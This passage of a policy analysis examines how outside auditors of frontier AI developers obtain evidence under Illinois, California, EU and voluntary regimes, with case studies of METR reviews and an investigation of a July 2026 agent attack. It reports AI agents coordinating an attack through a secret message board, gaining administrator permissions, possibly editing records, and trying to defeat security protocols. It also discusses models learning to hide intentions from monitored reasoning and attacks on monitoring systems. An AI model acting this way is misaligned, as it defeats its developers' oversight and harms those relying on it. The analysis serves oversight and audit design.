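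Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) later in September to speed up this work, citing apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that tried to defeat their developers' security protocols. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. These deadlines bring forward the rules for auditors but do not give auditors a right of access.

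The order also asked for expert advice on whether to go further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one proposal would require frontier developers to embed a designated verification organisation in their labs to conduct regular audits and evaluations. Another would require outside verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file under state law.

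Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November 2026. The experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those lacking independence or expertise. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, so that developers no longer choose their own.

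CalMatters' list of the recommendations does not include embedded auditors. Verification at every stage of training would probably require frequent access to a developer's systems, which might be easiest to arrange on site. But mandatory testing is not the same as embedding, because an auditor who visits once a month to test a model has much less opportunity to notice a problem than one who works in the building.

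If the state assigned auditors to developers, the auditors might get better access because they would no longer need a developer's goodwill to win the next contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs. But a developer could still refuse to hand over its logs unless lawmakers also gave auditors a right to them. The recommendations have no legal force, and from 7 December California legislators could introduce bills to enact them.

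### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Federal law doesn't currently give auditors of frontier developers a comparable claim. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act, but it is only a proposal, so an auditor can't invoke it against a developer that refuses access.

A federal law could nevertheless affect the rights auditors have in Illinois. The Illinois Act allows a state agency to designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead. Those rules must require independent audits of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, and their requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois. This comparison should probably include the auditor's access to evidence, since an audit based on the logs isn't equivalent to one based only on a summary. But the Act's test doesn't mention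 access, so a developer could argue for a looser comparison.

The White House has obtained promises from developers instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026).

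If a company promises to have an external auditor, the auditor still needs a contract that sets out which records it may read, what the company may withhold, who decides disputes and how long each side must keep the evidence. The company could let the auditor search its agent logs, but it could also keep its promise by hiring the auditor to review its written policies. Under an accord without enforceable access terms, the auditor can't insist on searching the logs. Such an accord also seems unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because a voluntary commitment doesn't require a developer to be audited.

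### The European Commission's powers over AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that providers must already maintain, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, so a request for "all materials relating to the incident" would be open to challenge for vagueness.

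Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models). The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, and can request access through an API (an interface for sending queries to the model) or other technical means, including source code. The wording is broad enough to support an argument for white-box access, although it doesn't mention weights or activations.

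Once the Commission has evidence, Article 93 allows it to request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. The article gives evaluators no additional access, but it makes their findings more consequential and may give the provider more reason to contest them.

In the log dispute, the Commission could request the 90 days of logs if it needed them to check, for example, whether the developer had properly assessed and reduced its model's systemic risks. It would have to explain that need in the request. An auditor hired by the developer could not rely on any of these articles, because independent experts share in the Commission's authority only if the Commission appoints them.

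Articles 91 to 93 give even those experts no express right to enter the developer's premises or interview its engineers. Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, which could answer some of an interviewer's questions. But the developer can choose who takes part, so the dialogue is a poor substitute for speaking privately to the engineer who was on call.

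A provider has no general right to refuse a Commission request because it covers trade secrets. The AI Act requires officials and others involved in enforcement to protect confidential information, including source code. Officials must also limit their requests to what is strictly necessary. A provider can use that limit to contest an overbroad request, and Article 94 gives it procedural rights that include the right to be heard. No separate neutral body rules on each disputed item before the Commission reads it. Article 92 requires the Commission to set detailed rules for evaluations in an implementing regulation, including how it selects and involves independent experts. Those rules would be the natural place for a faster procedure for such disputes.

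The AI Act's rules on keeping evidence also have gaps. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date, and those whose models carry systemic risk must document serious incidents. Neither duty clearly covers routine logs from the 90 days before an incident. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk AI systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough to save the logs in the dispute, but a customer's general-purpose agent may not count as high-risk.

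Officials must delete the data they collect once they no longer need it for its original purpose. This protects a developer's secrets, but the evidence may no longer exist if someone wants to re-examine an evaluation years later. California's ten-year rule preserves the basis of the auditor's results but leaves sensitive material at risk of theft for longer.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can also use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A signatory agrees to have qualified independent external evaluators test any of its models that carry systemic risk, unless it has already shown a similar model to be safe enough or can't find suitable evaluators after a genuine search.

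The Code is more detailed than the AI Act about what evaluators need. Signatories should give evaluators adequate access, which may include activations and word probabilities, as well as information such as the system prompt and earlier test results. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, the same minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their first two access levels. After a model's release, signatories should also give some external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

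These terms would help an evaluator rerun the agent's model. They would help much less with the old logs, because the Code's external evaluations mainly cover a model's capabilities and risks.

"Adequate" also leaves much to the signatory's judgement. A developer might offer word probabilities but refuse activations on security grounds, and the Code has no dispute procedure for an evaluator who disagrees. The AI Office can consider a signatory's conduct when it assesses compliance, but that may happen after the evaluator's 20 days have passed. The Code does require signatories to keep versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. Those versions could show what the company claimed about its model at the time, but not every action the model took.

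### What platform auditors can already demand

Private auditors of very large online platforms and search engines have a broader right of access. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer their oral or written questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

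This wording would solve several problems in the Illinois Act. "Relevant" is easier to satisfy than "reasonably necessary", because evidence can be relevant even if the auditor might not need it. The logs in the dispute would almost certainly qualify if the audit covered the agent's behaviour. The auditor could also question the engineers and visit their offices without having to argue that staff and offices count as "materials".

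Article 37 also requires auditors to protect the information they receive, including after the audit ends, but that duty must not adversely affect the performance of the audit. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could insist that the auditor keep the developer's agent instructions secret. It would find it harder to defend a note-taking ban that made it impossible to analyse the logs.

The European Commission supplemented these provisions with Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets detailed rules for audit methods, evidence and sampling. Auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. An auditor who accepted the company's description of its own systems without checking it would struggle to meet that standard. Auditors can therefore use the standard to justify their requests for evidence, whereas the Illinois Act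 refers only to generally accepted standards and best practices.

Even so, the platform rules don't name an independent person to decide whether a record is relevant. If auditors can't examine something or reach an opinion on it, they must explain why in the report. The explanation shows regulators where to look, but it doesn't preserve the evidence in the meantime. Platforms must keep the supporting documents for their own risk assessments for at least three years, but those documents may not include every log an auditor requests.

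The EU's Digital Services Act is useful for AI audits mainly as a precedent, because it doesn't apply to a company merely for training a frontier model. It gives private auditors a claim to a company's data, premises and answers without making them public officials. The case for copying it is strongest for records and interviews. Access to model weights carries a greater risk of theft, so AI rules might need more specific security terms than the rules for platform audits.

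The rules differ most in who can demand evidence and how much the company can limit its use:

| Instrument | What the auditor may see | What the developer or platform may restrict | Procedure for access disputes | What someone must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Notes, copying, retention and removal; place of review; disclosure | None | Developer: unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed, plus five years; redacted text for five years |
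| California SB 813 | No right of access | Anything, subject to contract | None | Verification organisation: text redacted from its own annual reports, for five years |
| California AB 1405 | No right of access, but the report must disclose material gaps | Anything, subject to contract | None | Auditor: information given to the developer and the basis of the results, for at least ten years |
| White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to | Anything, subject to contract | No enforceable procedure | No enforceable duty |
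| AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Commission: necessary information and model access, including source code; appointed experts act on its behalf | No general right to withhold trade secrets; officials must protect them and request only what is strictly necessary | Procedural rights against the Commission; no separate neutral review of each item | Provider: current technical documentation and records of serious incidents; officials must delete data they no longer need |
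| EU Code of Practice | Adequate access to the model and related information for external evaluators | Access that the signatory considers unnecessary or insecure, subject to AI Office oversight | None for evaluators | Signatory: versions of the model documentation for ten years after release |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | All relevant data and premises, plus answers to questions | Disclosure of confidential information, if this doesn't harm the audit | None, but the auditor must explain what it could not examine | Platform: supporting documents for risk assessments, for at least three years |

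## What have developers allowed outside evaluators to see?

The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so for now outsiders see an American developer's internal evidence mostly by agreement with the developer. METR's agreements are the best documented because it usually publishes the terms along with its findings. Brundage and colleagues might not call all of this work auditing, but the terms show what developers will share when no law requires it.

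### Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on a draft report about its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In the draft, Anthropic argued that the models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions they take on their own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the draft with and without its planned redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic also supplied a critique by an internal team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of the company's danger thresholds.

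METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous capability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be when acting alone. The answers remain confidential, and they are only the company's word. METR therefore asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, since an employee might spot a mistake, and to allow private interviews with people who hadn't yet seen them. Anthropic agreed to the interviews and called for volunteers. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist, but one interview is weak support for answers covering the whole of a model's training.

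Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Its first answer had been wrong or at least overconfident, even though the company was cooperating. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into training one model than another.

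Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions, and METR published the four criteria it used:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

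METR found the redactions justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about the differences between its models, because METR's conclusions relied on it, and Anthropic added a description to the public version. Anthropic also marked each redaction in place, so readers could see which arguments had gaps. This procedure works well for disputes over what to publish, but it doesn't help with disputes over what an evaluator may read, because METR already had the full text.

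A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR considered the review reasonable given the sensitivity of the material. Readers can't tell whether METR would have written anything differently without the review.

The 2026 reviews followed a similar pattern. METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published that May, carries over evidence from the previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model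 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report, one of the version Anthropic first sent and one of a revised version, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same in May. This change lets readers see what the company corrected after criticism. In 2025, they could see only that the number of issues fell from 17 minor and 6 significant in an earlier draft of METR's review to 9 minor and 3 significant in the published one.

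All these reviews start with an argument that the developer wrote, so reviewers can find a weak step in it more easily than an event the developer left out. METR recognised this problem in 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. A developer's statement that it found no worrying incidents is weak evidence if hardly anyone looked for them.

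### Four companies, and a way out

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR collected evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the AI agents they use internally, and wrote the assessment itself rather than starting from a company's own report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored such models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

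METR needed each company's approval to publish non-public information about it, but the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. This was an improvement on some earlier contracts, which required METR to submit whole evaluation reports for approval.

However, until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without anyone outside knowing. Readers see four companies named but can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. The option to leave probably also gave companies more bargaining power in disputes over particular passages, because a company that lost a dispute could withdraw all its evidence.

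METR says it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that it set a relatively high bar for objecting. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without any note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with them.

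The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But a customer or regulator might have a question METR didn't ask, and the redacted details could matter a great deal to the answer. A list of what is missing would help them more. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who helped explain the work in an online discussion, gave such a list: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. The list shows readers what kind of evidence is missing without revealing any secrets.

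### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 hack is the closest real parallel to the log dispute, because the investigators needed records of what agents had done. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

The investigators initially planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. On their second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The sample therefore provided little information about agents that used the same secret message board but took no part in the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts,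 which it had found by searching for the message board's name. The two sets overlapped and together came to about 1,300 transcripts, of which the first set contained just over a fifth.

The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check completeness, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many of those transcripts were incomplete, they had a record of only a little over 90% of it. Few other engagements have produced an estimate like this, which was possible only because the message board and the transcripts were separate records that the investigators could compare.

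The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned fixes. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour, but investigating this was also out of scope.

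The end date limited which events Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and it also made their evidence about the events in scope less trustworthy. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it, so they could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely to have changed the record materially but could not rule it out, and they had no transcripts from the days when it might have happened.

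The investigators could not read everything themselves because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). So they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model missed a large amount of data in one early chart, reported nonexistent differences between two datasets in another task, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

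OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed context about how it had trained and used the research model. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. The investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

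METR estimated in July that a thorough investigation of such an incident might take weeks or months, The Decoder reported, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A six-day investigation at OpenAI established basic facts, including that about 700 agents joined the attack. It could not determine which part of the training had caused the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would stop it.

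### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

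Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, and that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

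The Indian Express describes an existing contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a finding depends on a confidential fact, a developer with such a clause can block publication of the finding even without the right to approve the report. How much the developer can block depends on how the contract defines "confidential" and who applies the definition.

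The companies also worry that embedded staff might carry secrets to a rival. Proposed safeguards include having employees watch the evaluators as they work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, but an observer in the room would make it hard to interview an engineer privately. Evaluators can also reduce the risk themselves. For example, METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits access to a small group within METR.

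More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. In October the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced terms the following day that met some of these demands. According to NDTV, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they conceal. Other evaluators get less, under a system of three tiers that Anthropic is still developing:

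| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Starting with a trial period makes some sense, but it means that a new evaluator must first write a report that the company can block, and the company then decides whether to give that evaluator more rights.

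The right to dispute redactions publicly improves on the earlier terms, because a company that hides too much risks embarrassment. But METR can only tell readers that it disagrees, and no neutral person reviews the hidden text to decide who is right.

Even in the third tier, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of a model) stay off limits. Architecture could matter a great deal to safety. In *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, AI company workers describe efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing less of it down. An evaluator who can't examine the design may struggle to tell how much of a model's thinking its written reasoning leaves out. METR's 2025 checklist included a question about this, but a developer's confirmation is weaker evidence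 than the design itself.

OpenAI has also let evaluators work inside the company. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in the spring. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times, and an OpenAI spokeswoman promised news of further collaborations "imminently". OpenAI generally holds that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before the work starts. That would prevent some disputes, but in the July investigation, fixing the scope on the first day would have limited the investigators to 285 transcripts.

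METR published another review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, this time of the section on automated research.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. All three believe the company's stated reasons were pretexts.

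OpenAI says it fired three AI safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to the press, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's description of a "significant breach of trust".

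Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs and suspected that the three had passed information to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. Its security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. Balesni and Korbak say managers cited this as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

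Neither side has published evidence that would settle whether OpenAI enforced rules that any company with valuable secrets might have or, as the researchers claim, punished people for helping an investigation it had agreed to. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable whichever side is right, because staff can't easily avoid a mistake when nobody has told them what it was.

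An engineer who isn't sure which conversations with auditors are allowed will probably say less in an interview, and the auditor may never know what was left out. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. An audit contract could name the approved channels, state what employees may disclose through them, and protect anyone who keeps to those terms. It should also ban disappearing messages, because they leave the auditor with no record of what an employee said and the employee unable to prove what they didn't say.

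### What consent leaves to the developer

With developers' consent, investigations have produced evidence that no public document would have contained. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained a model, and investigators at OpenAI reconstructed an attack from the agents' own words. These companies cooperated voluntarily and can also refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body it had worked with before, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

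A developer that agrees to an outside evaluation usually still picks the evaluator, sets the scope and decides what counts as confidential. An evaluator can contest each of these choices, and METR often has. Its main means of pressure are persuasion and the possibility that its published report will reflect poorly on the developer.

Even the most generous of these arrangements might not be enough in the log dispute. OpenAI could hand over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts partly because they came from its own tests and so involved few promises to customers. The disputed logs come from agents working for business customers. The terms Anthropic gave METR exclude customer data, so under those terms an auditor working on site with an employee's laptop could still be refused the 90 days of logs. The auditor could report the refusal and ask for a copy with the customers' names masked.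 The developer would decide whether a masked log still counts as customer data, unless the contract had already settled it.

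## On what grounds can a developer, its staff or its customers object?

The lawyers in the log dispute cite customer data and trade secrets. A developer can also object on grounds of legal privilege, security, dangerous information, national security law or cost, and its staff may have objections of their own. A contract can list such grounds without explaining them. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November 2026 allow it to withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Wording this broad could cover the agent logs, the training code or an embarrassing email. An objection is more useful if the objector identifies the harm and the stage of handling that would cause it, because the auditor can then look for a way to get the evidence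 without causing that harm.

### Legal privilege

Lawyer-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from its opponents in court. The argument for it is that people are more candid with their lawyers when nobody else will read what they say. A developer that expected its opponents to see its questions might not ask a lawyer whether it had to report an incident, and might then fail to report it.

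Privilege differs in kind from the other grounds because merely showing a document to the auditor can cause the harm. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2020), it is well settled in the United States that a company waives the privilege by sharing a communication with any third party, including an independent auditor. The waiver covers the subject matter of the document, so sharing one memo could end the protection of a developer's other legal advice about the same incident. McGuireWoods, another law firm, cites a 2003 case in which a company lost its privilege by giving its auditor, KPMG, unredacted board minutes, which auditors of AI developers also have good reason to request.

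The owner of a trade secret has to take reasonable steps to keep it secret, but can show it to an auditor who owes a duty of confidence without losing protection. A confidentiality agreement can therefore answer a trade-secret objection to letting an auditor read the material, but it doesn't preserve lawyer-client privilege.

American courts are more lenient about work product, the material that lawyers and their clients prepare because they expect litigation. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Deloitte LLP* (2010). Dow Chemical had given its auditor, Deloitte, two documents analysing a tax dispute, because Deloitte would not otherwise issue a clean opinion on Dow's accounts. The government demanded the documents from Deloitte, arguing that Dow had given up their protection by sharing them. The court disagreed, holding that disclosing work product waives the protection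 only if it goes to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. Deloitte was not Dow's adversary in the tax dispute, and the accountants' professional code barred it from revealing a client's confidential information.

The court knew of no other federal appeals court that had decided the question, and it cited two trial courts that had found a waiver. An AI developer would also have to show that its auditor resembles Deloitte. A non-profit that evaluates models may not be bound by a professional code as accountants are, so its contract has to impose the duty of confidentiality. The D.C. Circuit had previously found that a promise of confidentiality "to the extent possible" was too weak, as was a promise only to warn the owner before releasing a document. Evaluators who want freedom to publish will be reluctant to promise more. A sensible compromise is to promise unqualified confidentiality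 for work product only and apply the ordinary publication terms to the rest of the evidence.

The auditor's links to the state matter too. The D.C. Circuit contrasted Deloitte with the US Defense Department's audit agency, which was part of a likely opponent of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT had lost its protection by giving that agency documents. A developer would probably run a similar risk if its evaluator worked for a government that might sue it. Under the Illinois Act the auditor is private, but the Attorney General receives the redacted report. That alone shouldn't make the auditor a channel to an adversary, since the court accepted that auditors can give an opinion without revealing everything they read.

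OpenAI may already face these risks. In November 2026, California sued the company over what the state's Attorney General called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors at about the same time. Its lawyers will presumably write about some of the events that the assessors want to understand.

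But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. The D.C. Circuit asks whether someone prepared a document "because of" expected litigation. A system that automatically records every agent session doesn't do so because of a lawsuit, and sending the logs to a lawyer afterwards doesn't change that. A lawyer's analysis of the logs would probably be protected. Some documents contain both protected and unprotected material. One disputed document in the Dow case was a memo Deloitte wrote about a meeting with Dow's lawyers, and the appeals court told the trial judge to read it privately and decide whether Deloitte could release a redacted version.

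The narrowest measure is for a lawyer outside the audit team to remove the legal advice before the auditor reads the file. That lawyer should act for the developer, because giving the unsorted file to the auditor's own lawyer might count as disclosure. The developer should also list each document it withholds, with the date, author, recipients and general subject, so that the auditor can challenge doubtful claims of privilege. The developer can avoid much of this work if engineers write a factual incident report and the lawyers' advice is kept in a separate document.

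European law gives less protection. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that privilege didn't cover two emails between a managing director and the company's in-house lawyer, which European Commission officials had found during a competition inspection. In Commission competition cases, privilege covers a communication only if it concerns the client's rights of defence and the lawyer isn't the client's employee. The court reasoned that an employed lawyer can't ignore the employer's commercial strategy and may have other duties. The lawyer in this case was also the company's coordinator for competition law.

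No ruling extends *Akzo* to the AI Act, but the Commission enforces both the Act and EU competition law and could make the same argument. An in-house lawyer who also sits on the committee that approves model releases would have a particularly weak claim to privilege. By contrast, the US government conceded that one of Dow's documents was work product even though an in-house lawyer had helped write it. National competition authorities in Europe apply their own countries' rules, some of which do protect in-house lawyers, according to WilmerHale's *No legal privilege in EU competition law investigations for in-house lawyers*. If a developer operates in several places, the same email could therefore be privileged in one and not in another.

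### Trade secrets

A developer may have spent years and a lot of money working out how to train a model or build an agent. A rival that learns the method can save most of that time and money, and no court can remove the knowledge afterwards. This is a strong reason to control copies and published details, but a weaker reason to stop an auditor from reading the material. Developers already show such material to outsiders. OpenAI says its four assessors can receive source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), depending on what each evaluation requires.

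Brundage and colleagues borrow protective measures from company mergers, where a buyer has to examine a competitor's secrets before owning the company. A "clean room" is an isolated place, physical or digital, for examining sensitive files. A "clean team" is a group of people who may read the files but take no part in decisions where knowing the contents would create a conflict of interest. In the log dispute, two named auditors could read the agent's internal instructions on a monitored company laptop and tell the rest of the audit team what the instructions do.

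Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then depend on the quality of the summary. Given the mistakes AI agents made in the Hugging Face investigation, having a person read the original information under strict conditions seems safer for now.

The Illinois General Assembly made confidential business information a ground for security protocols when an auditor reads a document, but not for redactions when a document is published. For example, a developer can require the auditor to read a confidential internal cost estimate in a locked room, but if the estimate isn't a trade secret, the developer can't redact it from the public report unless another ground applies, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research give the developer more protection, because they allow it to withhold information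 from the assessor altogether on intellectual property grounds.

### When the secret determines the risk

These measures work best when the secret is incidental to the audit, but sometimes it is what the auditor most needs to know. According to The Indian Express, someone with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

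Suppose a developer has a secret training method that rewards a model for finishing tasks quickly. The method makes the model commercially valuable, but it may also teach the model to get around safety checks. Testing the finished model might reveal a few instances of this, but to judge whether the training encourages it, the auditor needs to know what the training rewarded. A description that left this out would be nearly useless.

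Apollo Research's work at OpenAI will test how far an agreement can solve this problem. It will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and access to researchers who can explain them. Under the publication terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

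This is a reasonable way to handle publication. The auditor could report that the imaginary training method rewarded speed even when the model skipped a check, and leave out the formula. Readers would learn about the risk, and rivals would learn something about the method but not the formula. If even that sentence revealed the secret, the auditor could publish the conclusion and say that the main evidence for it is confidential.

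Reading is different because an auditor who hasn't seen the method can't responsibly conclude that it is safe, however good the developer's reasons for hiding it. The developer may still keep the method secret, but it should then have to accept that the auditor will report the question as open. The same applies whenever a conclusion depends on model architecture, which Anthropic's terms with METR exclude.

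### The fear of leaks to rivals

Developers worry most about evaluators who work for several companies. An evaluator who knows that one lab abandoned a method after six months may steer another lab away from it without meaning to. Even the date of an evaluation can reveal that a new model is nearly ready.

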